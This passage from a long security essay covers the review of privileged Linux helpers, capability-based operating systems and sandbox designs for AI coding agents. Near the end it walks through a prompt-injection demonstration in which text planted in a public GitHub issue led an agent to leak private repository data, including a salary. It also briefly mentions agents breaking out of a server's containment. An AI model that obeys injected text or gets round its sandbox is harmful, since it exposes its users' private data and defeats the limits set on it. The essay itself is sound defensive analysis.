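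The developers fixed the flaw by checking who owned the process and requiring an administrator's password. No stable release contained the original flaw. While writing up the case, the reviewers noticed that the fix did not check whether the process was in a container's user namespace. The password requirement kept ordinary users from exploiting this. The developers have since added the missing check, which was necessary because they plan to remove the password requirement.

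The same request had another flaw that could give root access, CVE-2026-4105, which became public on 13 March 2026 (GCVE, 2026). SUSE explains that the daemon did not properly check the class of machine the caller specified. A further flaw, in systemd 259, let users reach the host through Varlink, a newer message system that systemd offers alongside D-Bus. SUSE rates this flaw as moderate.

SUSE's team had reviewed the changes in version 259 and reported no problems. It had also warned in 2025 that offering both D-Bus and Varlink gave reviewers two routes into the same code to track. The team seems to have missed a flaw in an area it had correctly identified as difficult.

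Even after a review finds a flaw, the fix may take longer. In April 2026, Gerstner's *plasma-login-manager* (2026) reported on KDE's new login manager, which is mostly a copy of an older one with a new root helper. The helper gave the restricted account that runs the login screen several ways to become root. LWN's *Security review of Plasma Login Manager* quotes the review team's verdict that there was "effectively no separation" between that account and root. KDE had no fix ready and planned one for 12 May.

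The review of another new KDE component, plasma-setup, went better because no stable release contained it yet. The SUSE Security Team worked with the developer in public and spent two weeks reviewing the fixes. The fixed helper checked its input carefully, dropped root privileges before touching users' files, and accepted requests only from its own service account.

### Packagers' objections

Packagers complain mainly about delay and disruption. On an openSUSE mailing list, a contributor named Dominique objected that a new check would break packages without warning, and questioned whether the items it covered were riskier than any program someone runs through sudo. Matthias, of the security team, replied that a root D-Bus service can open a security hole as soon as it is running, without the user doing anything. He also apologised for underestimating the disruption. The team approved the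 affected packages at once and promised to review them afterwards.

This was a fair compromise, but it means that some approved packages have not been read by anyone. KDE's font helper was in a similar position because it entered openSUSE before the rule existed, and the team then lacked the resources to check all the older packages. SUSE's reviews also don't cover services from software that users install as snaps. The team accepted a feature that makes these services available on openSUSE, and asked the packagers to tell users that they aren't covered.

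*Removal of Deepin Desktop from openSUSE due to Packaging Policy Violation* (SUSE Security Team, 2025) describes a much longer dispute, over a Chinese desktop environment. The first review request, for a single component, arrived in December 2017. The team was reorganising and took about half a year to start work, then found that the component let any user run several commands as root. Deepin's developers were slow to produce complete fixes, so the team did not approve it until August 2021. Reviews of other components stalled for years.

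In April 2021, the packager added a package that bypassed the check. It displayed a "license agreement" describing the security team's doubts about Deepin. If the user accepted, it unpacked the unapproved D-Bus and polkit files directly into system directories. The reviewers did not discover this until January 2025, because they had assumed most of Deepin had passed review by then. They removed the Deepin desktop from openSUSE, although they did not think the packager had acted in bad faith.

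The packager's frustration is understandable, and SUSE caused part of the delay. But the team could hardly have approved Deepin's file manager, which had a root service that let any user add people to any group or overwrite almost any file. Later versions fixed some of these flaws and added new ones. The workaround also left the decision to users, who could accept it with one keypress during installation but weren't equipped to judge the code. OpenAI found the same pattern with Codex, where frequent approval prompts led people to grant full access. A review process has to be quick enough that people don't bypass it, so reviewers can't examine everything with the same care.

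### What stronger assurance costs

An external audit gives one program more attention than a distribution usually can. The first audit of sudo-rs took ten working days, nine to review the code and one to write the report. *Secure Code Review Report* (Jegher and Bointon, September 2023) describes one moderate and two minor problems. The moderate one arose because sudo-rs put the caller's user name into a file path without checking it for characters with a special meaning in paths. A user whose name contained such characters could damage system files, but creating such an account normally requires root. Ferrous Systems' *sudo-rs' first security audit* adds that the original sudo had a milder version of the flaw, which its maintainer also agreed to fix.

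Ten days is not unusually short. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) reports that a 2025 audit of RSTUF, software for distributing files securely, took 22 person-days.

Jegher and Bointon judged sudo-rs "sound and robust" but stressed that they had examined it at one point in time. They recommended a new audit before every major release or every quarter. According to Trifecta Tech Foundation's *sudo-rs*, the second audit came almost two years later, in August 2025, when auditors examined version 0.2.8.

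Version 0.2.8 had at least two flaws that became public only after that audit. One was the login flaw that recorded the wrong account, according to FreeBSD's *sudo-rs* (2025). The other let people with permission to edit only certain files place files in other directories. FreeBSD's *security/sudo-rs* (2026) dates the second flaw's discovery to 31 August 2026 and lists every version from 0.2.8 until the fix in 0.2.15 as affected. Neither flaw affected a default configuration, which may partly explain why nobody found them sooner.

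Ubuntu did a lighter check before making sudo-rs the default. Quattrin (2025), who carried it out, called it a quick look at the program's maintainability and said it should not count as a full audit. He examined version 0.2.5, which already had the login flaw. He did notice a different bug, and the developers answered his message in about an hour. Their quick and competent response doesn't show that the code is correct, but it matters because the program will certainly have more flaws.

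Audits of other Rust programs have been less reassuring. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays the results of an audit of a Rust version of the standard Unix commands, which produced 73 findings, seven of them critical. Those commands do a different job from sudo-rs, so the counts aren't comparable, but they don't support the idea that a Rust program needs no audit.

The most thorough alternative is a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification requires. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, completed one in 2009. These figures come from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, published by the research group behind it:

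| | seL4 in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly |
| Code covered by the proof | 7,500 lines of C |
| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines, which a computer checked |
| Total work | About 25 person-years, including design and new research tools |
| Estimate for doing it again | Less than 10 person-years |
| Bugs found before verification began in earnest | 16 |
| Bugs found during verification of the C code | 144 |

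The total comes to one person-year per 300 lines of proved code. By comparison, SUSE's reviewers read synce4l, a root daemon of about 7,000 lines, in early January 2025 and found no problems. The two methods give very different levels of assurance, and the 144 bugs suggest that a proof can expose many bugs that earlier testing missed.

The 2009 proof left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the binary code that the machine runs, and proved that the kernel enforces its access rules (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*).

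A proof also depends on its specification. AppArmor's code checked the privileges of the process that wrote to a control file, as its developers intended. If their specification had required that check, a proof would have confirmed that the code was correct, and the confused deputy flaw would have remained. Similarly, even if someone proved that a network proxy enforces its allow list, data could still leave through an allowed site.

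### The arithmetic of many helpers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often a serious flaw survives review, and 5% is just a convenient guess.

Suppose a machine has ten privileged helpers, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one has a serious flaw. To bring that down to 5%, reviewers would need to reduce each helper's chance p until (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.95, which gives a p of about 0.5%. Reviewers who would accept a 5% risk from a single helper would therefore need to make each of the ten about ten times safer to keep the risk for the whole machine at 5%.

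That calculation covers only flaws within a single helper. Two correct programs can still be dangerous together, as snap-confine and the cleanup service were, and ten helpers form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If each pair had even a 0.5% chance of a harmful interaction, again independently, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.995⁴⁵, or about 20%. An eleventh helper would add ten more pairs. Interactions can also involve more than two programs. Ten helpers form 120 groups of three, and the AppArmor attack that ended with the mail program, Postfix, also involved su and sudo.

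Most pairs of helpers have little to do with each other, so reviewers can start with those that share a directory, a configuration format, a credential or a message system. This group would include everything that KAuth's faulty files affected.

Flaws are rarely independent, either, because helpers often share libraries, developers and coding habits. SUSE's reviewers repeatedly found the same unsafe use of one polkit feature in different Deepin services. In the extreme case, where all ten helpers have the same flaw or none does, the chance of at least one flawed helper falls from 40% to 5%. The average number of flawed helpers is still half of one, but if one is flawed, all ten are. Correlation therefore makes trouble less frequent but more severe. It is especially harmful where one helper is meant to catch another's mistakes. But a reviewer who recognises a shared mistake can look for it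 in every helper.

Unequal authority matters more, because the 40% is the chance of any serious flaw, regardless of how much damage it could do. Suppose that one helper runs as root while each of the other nine can only damage a single project. If extra review cuts the root helper's risk from 5% to 1%, the chance of a flaw somewhere falls only from 40% to 38%, but the chance of losing the whole machine through a flaw in that helper falls by four-fifths. Someone trying to minimise the number of flaws might miss this benefit and spread the work evenly.

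### What should set the effort

Reviewers should consider a program's authority first, since it limits how much harm a flaw can do. But authority is a poor guide unless they also consider how much privileged code a caller can reach. Synce4l runs as root, is written in C and listens to a network, but other machines can send it only one number that matters, and a false one can harm only the clock signal it manages. Bootkitd, which changes how a machine starts, accepts requests only from root, so its callers have nothing to gain by attacking it. Sudo accepts complicated input from everyone, and its worst flaw was in the code that read that input.

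Agent sandboxes differ most from desktops in how likely the caller is to be hostile. openSUSE's *Security Documentation* explains that polkit trusts users in an active local session the most, because they are probably sitting at the machine. Some services let these users make requests without a password. An agent running under the developer's account might get the same trust if its sandbox lets it contact D-Bus. A service that SUSE rightly accepts for desktop users could then be open to a hostile agent without anyone having reviewed that exception.

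The remaining two factors affect how widely and how often to review. A helper that shares files or settings with many other programs needs a reviewer who knows those programs too. A helper that changes often needs repeated reviews, which can become the largest part of the work. Systemd moved to more frequent releases, and SUSE's team received four more review requests after version 258. The reviewers of libpgpr, a mature library that checks package signatures, thought a future change was the biggest danger.

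Applied to the helpers around a coding agent, these factors lead to quite different treatment:

| Helper | Why it is risky | Sensible effort |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy under its own account that only forwards connections | Little authority, but a hostile caller writes the hostnames | Careful reading and malformed-input tests of the code that interprets names |
| Proxy that decrypts traffic and adds keys | Holds secrets and must interpret complete requests | An external audit, with a new review whenever the rules or that code change |
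| Package server shared by many agents | Internet access, a large amount of reachable code and many interactions | Outside limits on its connections and storage, since no review could cover it all |
| Docker's daemon | Root on the host, through an interface built to control containers | Keep it out of the agent's reach |

Further code review of the package server and Docker's daemon is a poor use of effort. A reviewer could spend months on either, and one missed mistake could still give a hostile caller root or internet access. Reducing what the agent can reach takes less work and is more reliable.

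### Reviewing with AI

AI models can now find serious flaws in privileged helpers. OpenAI's agents did so in the summer of 2026 while attacking an Artifactory server, and defenders need the same skill to review a helper.

*Three years of Rusty sudo* (Schoolderman, 2026) reports that ZeroPath, which sells AI tools for finding flaws in code, published several fixes for the original sudo in March 2026, some of them for memory errors. It does not say how much of this work was automated. Many of the memory errors were in code for sending logs to a separate server, a feature that sudo-rs doesn't have. So sudo still had undiscovered errors after decades of use and despite an experienced maintainer, and leaving out a feature again reduced the amount of code that needed review.

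ZeroPath helped by supplying fixes, because finding a flaw is often quicker than fixing it. The AppArmor patches took eight months, and KDE released version 6 without redesigning its font helper even though the reviewers had explained the problem. As of April 2026, SUSE's team had not found time to check Deepin's reported fixes for its latest flaws. These delays all followed reports from human reviewers. If AI multiplies the reports without also helping to write, test and install the fixes, the number of known but unrepaired flaws will grow, and attackers will be able to find many of them with similar tools. A faster search also cannot replace outside limits on a program as large as Artifactory, where agents found another way out within two days of its repair.

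AI review looks most useful where human reviewers have the least time. A model could read every new version of a root daemon, not only those that change its D-Bus configuration, and could list the files that each pair of helpers shares. People would still have to decide whether a font installer should be able to move any file on the machine. If one model reviews all ten helpers, it may miss the same kinds of flaws in each, so a human or a different model should also check the helpers with the most authority.

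Proofs may benefit even more, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof whether a person or a model wrote it. That could make assurance closer to seL4's practical for a small launcher or proxy. The people responsible would then spend their time on the specification, since the checker cannot establish whether it describes the right behavior.

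## Capability-based operating systems

An operating system based on capabilities keeps a name and the authority to use it together. In many programs, this rules out mistakes like the one in Tymshare's compiler, which used Tymshare's authority with a file name supplied by the customer. Reviewers would then have less to check.

### Capabilities compared with access lists

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants the right to use it. It also specifies the kind of use, so a capability to read a file differs from one to write to it. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) contrasts this with a path name, which anyone can type. A path identifies a file, but the system needs other information to decide whether to open it.

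A program can get a capability in three ways. It can create an object and receive the first capability for it, another program can pass it one, or its creator can supply one when the program starts. A program cannot use an object without a capability for it, no matter who is running the program.

The table shows who could write to three files at Tymshare if the engineers had limited each program to what it needed.

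| | Customer's output file | Statistics file | Billing file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Yes | No | No |
| Compiler | No | Yes | No |
| Billing program | No | No | Yes |

Permissions can be written as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. An access list is one column of this table, stored with the file. A capability system stores each row with its user or program. Since both contain the same entries, many researchers concluded that the two methods were equivalent. Miller and colleagues called this the Equivalence Myth, pointing out that the table describes permissions at one moment and leaves out the rules for changing them.

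They also found practical differences between access lists and capabilities. An access list refers to users, so a program needs a separate name for the file, and that name can come from someone who has no right to use the file. The list also has to identify its users in advance, so systems rely on long-lasting categories such as user accounts, and every program a user runs gets all of that user's permissions. A capability system can give each running program its own set of permissions.

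Linux capabilities also belong to individual processes, but there is a fixed number of them, and none can refer to a single file. One, for example, lets a process change the owner of any file on the machine.

### The compiler with two descriptors

Hardy's compiler could use Unix file descriptors as its capabilities, since a program cannot make one up. It would then work like this:

1. Tymshare gives the compiler a descriptor for the statistics file and no license for the rest of SYSX.
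2. A customer types a command that names a file for debugging output. The customer's shell, which has only the customer's authority, opens that file for writing.
3. The shell passes the open descriptor to the compiler.
4. The compiler writes debugging output to the customer's descriptor and statistics to Tymshare's.

If the customer names the billing file, the shell fails to open it in the second step, so the compiler never receives a descriptor for it. The same happens with the statistics file, which a narrower license would not have protected. The compiler doesn't need a list of forbidden files, because it never checks whether a customer may use a file.

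A careless programmer could still send the debugging output to the wrong descriptor. But that error would occur for every customer, so ordinary testing would probably reveal it, whereas the original flaw appeared only when someone chose an unusual file name.

This design works only if the compiler has no other way to open files. If the compiler kept its license for SYSX and accepted even one file by name, the flaw could return. Attackers of AppArmor also passed a descriptor to a privileged program, but the kernel added the privileges of whichever program wrote to it. In a pure capability system, a descriptor from an ordinary user conveys only the rights that the user had, regardless of which program writes to it.

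### Can capabilities be contained and withdrawn?

Miller and colleagues also answered two common objections to capabilities. One is that capabilities spread out of control, because anyone who has one can pass it on. Boebert published an influential version of this argument in 1984. In his example, one program handles secrets and a second does not. The first program may read the second's memory but must not write to it. The second program stores its own write capability in that memory, and the first reads it and can then use it to pass secrets out.

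The argument assumes that programs can store capabilities wherever they store data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data and require separate permission to transfer them, so the secret program could read the data without picking up the capability. A program also cannot pass anything to another program unless it has been given a capability to reach that program.

The other objection is that nobody can withdraw a capability after sharing it, but Redell described a way to do this in 1974. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob access to a file. She gives him a capability for a forwarder, a small object that relays his requests to the file, instead of her own capability for the file. She can later switch the forwarder off, which ends access for Bob and anyone he shared his capability with.

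These answers are convincing when the kernel protects capabilities. They do not cover capabilities that are just secret strings, and Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's argument holds wherever a system cannot distinguish capabilities from data. The token that lets a coding agent upload its work is such a string, so any program that can read it and send text can give it away.

### KeyKOS

Tymshare began developing its own capability system in 1975, about two years before the events in Hardy's story, so that customers who distrusted one another could safely share a computer. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Hardy and colleagues, describes the resulting system, which began running customers' applications in January 1983.

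KeyKOS calls its capabilities keys. A running program has 16 general slots for keys and can affect anything outside itself only by sending a message through one of those keys. Each message can contain a number that selects an operation, up to 4,096 bytes of data and up to four keys. The sender can include only keys that it already holds. Only the kernel can read or change the bits inside a key, so programs cannot forge keys.

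If a program holds the key, it can send the message. The kernel never checks a user's permissions or handles file names. Disk space and processor time also require keys, so a program cannot use more of either than someone has granted it.

A service can give its clients different keys, each marked with a number that the kernel includes with every message sent using that key. The service can use the number to sort its clients into classes with different rights. OpenAI's package server had no comparable way to separate the many workloads that logged in with one shared credential.

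The compiler example left open how the compiler gets Tymshare's capability without the customer getting it too. KeyKOS solves this with a factory, which *Computer security system* (Hardy, 1986) describes as a way for two parties to share resources securely. A builder puts a program and whatever it needs into the factory and then seals it. Once it is sealed, the builder's only key to the factory is one of a special type. Customers ask the factory for new copies of the program. A compiler factory could therefore include the key to the statistics file in each copy without exposing that key to the customer.

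KeyKOS saves the whole system every few minutes, including running programs and their keys (capabilities). After a power failure, programs resume from the last save with the authority they had then. Most operating systems have to restart their services and grant each one its authority again, which leaves many opportunities for errors in the startup code.

KeyKOS's privileged code consists of about 20,000 lines of C and fewer than 2,000 lines of assembly. In *Security in KeyKOS*, Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues present this small size as one of the system's main advantages.

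### OpenSSH keeps its helper but shrinks it

Developers can get part of this benefit on ordinary Unix. The server for OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, needs root's authority to check passwords and start sessions for different users, but it also has to read complicated messages from strangers on the internet. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server into two processes so that the code reading those messages no longer runs as root.

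One process, the monitor, keeps root's authority. The other handles all network traffic. At first, it runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty directory. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor one of a few permitted requests. The monitor tracks the login's progress and accepts only the requests that make sense at that stage. It shuts down if it receives any other.

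Provos and colleagues designed the requests to reveal as little as possible. For example, the server proves its identity with a private key that the unprivileged process cannot access. That process sends the monitor the data to be signed and receives only a signature. When a user needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes back its file descriptor. After a successful login, a process with only the user's own authority replaces the unprivileged one.

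About 25% of OpenSSH's own code still ran with privilege after the change, or 32.3% (8,391 of 25,980 lines) with the libraries included. Provos and colleagues estimated that two-thirds of new programming errors would therefore no longer give an attacker extra privileges. The estimate assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. The true share may be higher, because the unprivileged part includes the code that reads network packets, where attackers have the most opportunity.

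Earlier flaws are evidence for the design. An arithmetic error in the packet code had let attackers become root without logging in, and a flaw in a compression library might have done the same. Under the new design, both pieces of code ran without privilege. No review of OpenSSH's own code could have found the library's flaw. The design also limited the damage from two flaws that researchers found only later.

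To separate privileges in OpenSSH, the developers changed about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines of code and added about 3,000, with no significant loss of speed. OpenSSH has since made the separation mandatory. But the monitor is still a privileged helper that acts on requests from a process an attacker may control, so Provos and colleagues recommended a careful audit of the code that receives those requests.

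### Capsicum in FreeBSD

OpenSSH's developers had to build their unprivileged process from tools that Unix provides for other purposes, such as spare user accounts. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) presented a system designed for creating such processes, which later became part of the FreeBSD operating system.

A program makes one system call to enter capability mode. It cannot leave, and any process it starts is in the same mode. In this mode, the kernel refuses requests that use names shared by the whole machine, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses. The program can still use the descriptors it holds, and a descriptor for a directory lets it open files inside that directory but not above it. Running a setuid program gives it no extra authority.

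Capsicum also lets a program limit what a file descriptor can be used for. An ordinary descriptor often permits more than its holder needs. For example, a program can change a file's permission bits through a descriptor opened only for reading. Capsicum adds a list of permitted operations to the descriptor, chosen from about 60, and the kernel checks the list whenever a program uses the descriptor. A program can shorten the list before passing the descriptor on, but no program can lengthen it.

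Watson and colleagues tried this on tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic and has a history of security flaws. It opens its source of traffic first and then interprets packets for the rest of its run, so they needed only two new lines of code to enter capability mode between these steps. They found that tcpdump could still use an inherited descriptor to read what the user typed, so they restricted that descriptor too.

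The change also broke tcpdump's display of computer names. The DNS lookup code didn't open its configuration file until the first lookup, and by then the kernel blocked access to it. Watson and colleagues fixed this by sending lookups to a daemon outside the sandbox. This added a privileged helper that accepts names as text, so an attacker who took over tcpdump might be able to send data out in those names, just as one might through the network filter of an agent sandbox.

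Watson and colleagues moved the compression code of the tool gzip into a separate process that receives only two descriptors, one for input and one for output. The change added 409 lines to gzip's code, or about 16%, and 2.4 milliseconds each time gzip started.

Capsicum's designers compared sandboxes for the Chromium browser. The Capsicum version needed about 100 lines of code, against 605 for the Linux version with a setuid helper and 22,350 for the Windows version. The designers acknowledged that this result depended on earlier work by Chromium's developers, who had already divided the browser into separate processes.

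### seL4

Capsicum adds capabilities to a large existing kernel, whereas the seL4 microkernel leaves almost everything out of the kernel. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) puts seL4 at around 10,000 lines of code, compared with about 20 million for Linux. seL4 isolates programs from one another and lets one program call a function in another only if the caller has a capability for that function. File systems, network software and most hardware drivers run as ordinary programs, each in its own sandbox.

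In a capability-based system, an attacker who takes over the network software gets only the capabilities that software holds. In Linux, the same code runs inside the kernel, where a flaw can expose the whole machine. Heiser cites a study by his own research group of Linux flaws rated critical, which found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical. These figures measure the benefit of a small kernel, so they are not evidence for capabilities in particular.

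Capabilities make it easier to prove limits on what a program can do. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood et al.) proves that the seL4 kernel limits what each program can write and how its authority can change. Given the capabilities each program starts with, an engineer can work out the most a hostile program could ever alter. On Unix, that calculation would have to include every setuid program and root daemon the hostile program could reach.

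### Which confused deputies capabilities prevent

Rajani and colleagues used a model written in a small programming language to test the claim that capabilities prevent confused-deputy attacks. They counted a program as safe if, for every protected item, the attacker either could not affect the item's final value or could have written that value without a deputy.

Capabilities, unlike access lists, stopped attacks in which the attacker tells the deputy which item to change, as Tymshare's customer did. An attacker who cannot obtain a capability for the item cannot pass one to the deputy.

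But a deputy often holds its own capability for the item. The attacker then only has to influence how the deputy uses it, which capabilities do not prevent. Rajani and colleagues give the example of a web server that copies a visitor's text into a database. The visitor has no access to the database and doesn't choose where the server writes, but does choose what it writes.

Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack if two conditions hold. First, the deputy's code must not contain a write capability for any protected item that the attacker cannot write to. Second, the computer's memory must not contain such a capability when the program starts. Code marked as acting for someone else is exempt from the first condition, but the guarantee does not cover it.

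These conditions avoid the problem by ruling out nearly all useful deputies, since a deputy is useful because it can do something its caller cannot. Rajani and colleagues say the conditions make their language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tymshare's compiler, for example, needs its capability for the statistics file. Its programmers could satisfy the first condition only by marking the statistics code as an exception, and someone would then have to review that code in the usual way.

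The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, since it covers unauthorised writing but not leaks of secret data. The model checks every value a program computes against a security policy, which Rajani and colleagues admit takes a lot of computation. KeyKOS makes no such checks because it relies on keys that programs cannot forge.

As an alternative, Rajani and colleagues proposed tracking where data came from. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it and blocks writes of low-labeled values to protected items. The full version also tracks how untrusted data affects a program's control flow. It prevents all confused-deputy attacks in their language without the two conditions, but it takes more computation and blocks some harmless programs.

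A prompt injection usually works by influencing how an AI agent uses the access it already has. If an agent holds a capability to upload files to one repository, hostile text cannot give the agent access to another repository, but it can still cause the agent to upload the wrong file. CaMeL, an experimental design for agents, therefore tracks where data comes from.

### What remains trusted

Every capability system depends on its kernel, and these kernels vary widely in size. KeyKOS has about 20,000 lines of C, while seL4 is smaller and has a correctness proof that took years. Capsicum relies on the whole FreeBSD kernel, which Watson and colleagues counted at 3.8 million lines. A flaw anywhere in that code might let a program escape from capability mode.

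The system also depends on whoever hands out the first capabilities. Heiser limits the claims about seL4's security to correctly configured systems. The thesis *Secure architectures on a verified microkernel* presents a program that reduces the risk of misconfiguration by distributing capabilities according to a formal description of the system, along with a proof that the program works correctly. But if an engineer writes a description that gives an agent the wrong directory, the program will still grant the agent access to it.

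Helpers that accept names as text are the third source of risk. In the compiler example, the shell could safely turn a name into a descriptor because it had only the customer's authority. A package server or network proxy, however, uses its own authority to act on the names it receives. Running such a helper on seL4 would limit what else an attacker could reach through it, but would not fix a bug in how it parses hostnames.

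A capability also restricts its holder only as much as the service behind it does. An open connection to Docker's daemon is a file descriptor, which one program can pass to another like a capability, but whoever holds it can ask the daemon for any file on the host by path. Replacing a password with a capability for the same service would not make that service less powerful.

### Why desktops kept access lists

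The most obvious drawback is the work of porting programs. A program written for Unix is designed to open any file its user can open, and its libraries may do so at unpredictable moments, as tcpdump's did. Dividing a program into processes can also introduce errors. When Watson and colleagues divided gzip, they forgot to pass the user's chosen compression level to the new process, so it used the wrong setting. They noticed only because the sandboxed version was suspiciously fast. They called this extra difficulty for programmers the largest single problem with Capsicum and similar designs.

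Someone also has to supply the rest of the operating system for seL4. Heiser calls seL4 the "assembly language of operating systems" and advises developers to use a framework on top of it. They can use Linux's drivers and file systems by running Linux in virtual machines, but this brings back large amounts of ordinary code in each virtual machine.

Revoking a capability takes planning, because Alice can withdraw Bob's access only if she gave him a forwarder. An administrator can delete his name from an access list at any time. Habitat Chronicles objects that such lists give a false picture of who has access, because people share passwords. That is often true, but a list at least gives an administrator a starting point for finding out who has access. A capability system has an equivalent record only if someone designed the forwarders to keep one.

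The interfaces were also unfamiliar. Bomberger and colleagues expected three of KeyKOS's basic ideas, including capabilities, to be new to most Unix programmers. KeyKOS could run existing Unix programs through a compatible version of Unix, which made it easier to adopt. But a program that opens files by name can still be a confused deputy inside that Unix, even if it cannot affect the rest of the machine.

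The large stock of existing software seems the best explanation for why desktop users stayed with access lists, though none of these sources measures this. Habitat Chronicles describes an opportunity for capability systems in embedded devices, which do a narrow job and often have less need to work with existing software. Speed probably mattered as well, since Watson and colleagues say that vendors rejected microkernels in favour of faster conventional kernels. Speed is a weaker explanation in the case of Capsicum, which added almost no delay to tcpdump. According to *An Overview of Capsicum* (2015), Capsicum's practical advantage is that developers can migrate gradually, one program at a time.

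Agent sandboxes face much the same obstacle as desktops, because a coding agent has to run compilers, package managers and test tools that expect ordinary file paths, and nobody is likely to rewrite them all. Capabilities are more promising in the launcher and the network proxy. These are often written for the sandbox, so their developers can give each one a few restricted descriptors without changing the tools the agent runs.

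## Agent designs that need fewer privileged exceptions

An agent that holds its user's permissions and reads text written by strangers can itself become a confused deputy, even if every helper, such as a launcher or a proxy, is carefully restricted and works correctly.

### The agent as a deputy

In May 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's official connector, which lets an agent read and change a user's repositories (stored projects) on the code-hosting site. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing a prompt injection. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the injection and fetched information from the private repositories, including the test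 user's salary. It then put that information into a proposed code change on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The connector's code had no flaw, since it carried out requests from an agent the user had authorised. The agent could read private repositories that the attacker could not, and the attacker's text caused it to use that access.

The agent is in one respect a worse deputy than Tymshare's compiler. Engineers could make each part of the compiler's code use the right authority, but a language model processes the user's request and the stranger's issue as one text, and no part of its code acts only on the user's behalf.

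Each service that a user connects adds to the agent's authority. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) points out that an agent connected to a file system, a database, an email account and a shell always has the authority of all four. An injection in an email can lead the agent to run a shell command, and the system doesn't record that the instruction came from an email.

The available fixes for the GitHub leak were all partial. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that developers could avoid the leak by checking each action before approving it, but the researchers suspected that many users choose to always allow actions. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) made its connector block calls that would expose passwords or keys in public repositories. That block wouldn't catch a salary, which doesn't look like a password, and most users can bypass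 it. Invariant Labs suggested a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. That would have prevented this leak, but it would inconvenience people whose work spans several projects.

Code outside the agent has to enforce whichever rule a user picks. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that checks file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes input. An attacker who takes over the input code may therefore be able to bypass the check.

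### Sandlock: confinement without root

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) moves much of this enforcement into the Linux kernel without a root launcher. The sandbox also doesn't need user namespaces, so it works on machines where an administrator has disabled them.

Sandlock makes each decision as early as it reliably can. The kernel enforces decisions that can be made before a command starts. Landlock restricts access to files, network ports and other processes, and a system-call filter blocks other dangerous operations. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and will not run with weaker protection on an older kernel.

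Other decisions depend on what the command does while it runs. For these, Linux can pause a system call and let another process decide what happens. Sandlock has a supervisor outside the sandbox for this purpose, which handles:

- connections that the policy limits to particular hosts or web pages
- limits on memory and on the number of processes
- file changes that Sandlock holds back until the user keeps or discards them
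- rules that change during a run, such as closing the network when package installation ends and the tests begin

The supervisor is a privileged helper, but it needs only the developer's own authority. A flaw in it could expose the developer's files but would not by itself give an attacker root. All of Sandlock is about 7,000 lines of Rust, short enough for a reviewer to read.

Two of Sandlock's design choices prevent errors found in other helpers. First, the supervisor copies a network address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself from that copy, so a hostile program cannot redirect the connection by changing the address in its memory after the check. Second, Sandlock forbids wildcards in hostnames and looks up each permitted name only once, at the start. The flaw in Claude Code's proxy needed a wildcard, so it could not arise here. Because of the single lookup, a service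 whose address changes during a long session would presumably become unreachable.

On the one workstation Wang and Zheng used, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and the same command took about 44 times as long in Docker. The Redis database handled 75,200 writes per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without it. Messages that pass through the supervisor take 55 microseconds per round trip instead of 20, but the delay hardly matters to an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for its model. Python, Node and two common development tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories.

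The evidence for security is more limited. Sandlock correctly allowed or refused an action in all ten tests, but these were simple checks, and nobody was trying to break out. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their claims and recommend a microVM when hostile customers share a machine.

Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private files without network access, then pass its results to another that can use the network but can't open those files. An attacker who takes over one stage doesn't gain the other's permissions. But Sandlock doesn't control what one stage sends to the next, so hostile text can be passed along with the legitimate results.

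### Why developers leave the sandbox off

Sandlock removes two possible reasons for working without a sandbox: the need for root and slow startup. Prasakis's informal survey of 68 coding-agent users suggests that other reasons matter more. Seven of the users had stopped using a sandbox and 35 had never used one. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

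The 33 people who had used sandboxes complained most about getting network connections to work and having to set up their tools and logins again (eight people each), followed by sharing files with the host (seven). Fewer complained about performance. A third of the respondents worked in security, so developers in general probably don't use sandboxes more than the respondents did.

If most non-users have never thought about sandboxes, vendors could probably protect more people by turning one on by default than by improving its isolation. A default sandbox would also have to address the complaints, most of which concern things that cross the sandbox's boundary. SideKernel, which Prasakis built in response, handles these by adding exceptions. It automatically shares the current directory, makes network ports opened in the sandbox available on the host, and uses a proxy outside the sandbox to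 add login credentials to the agent's requests. Prasakis accepts that an agent could therefore destroy files in the shared directory or expose a malicious service to the host.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that stops untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions but does not confine the agent's code. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out the agent's plan.

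*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design with a plan for a short task. A user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a team's channel messages and tell him about a meeting at 3 pm.

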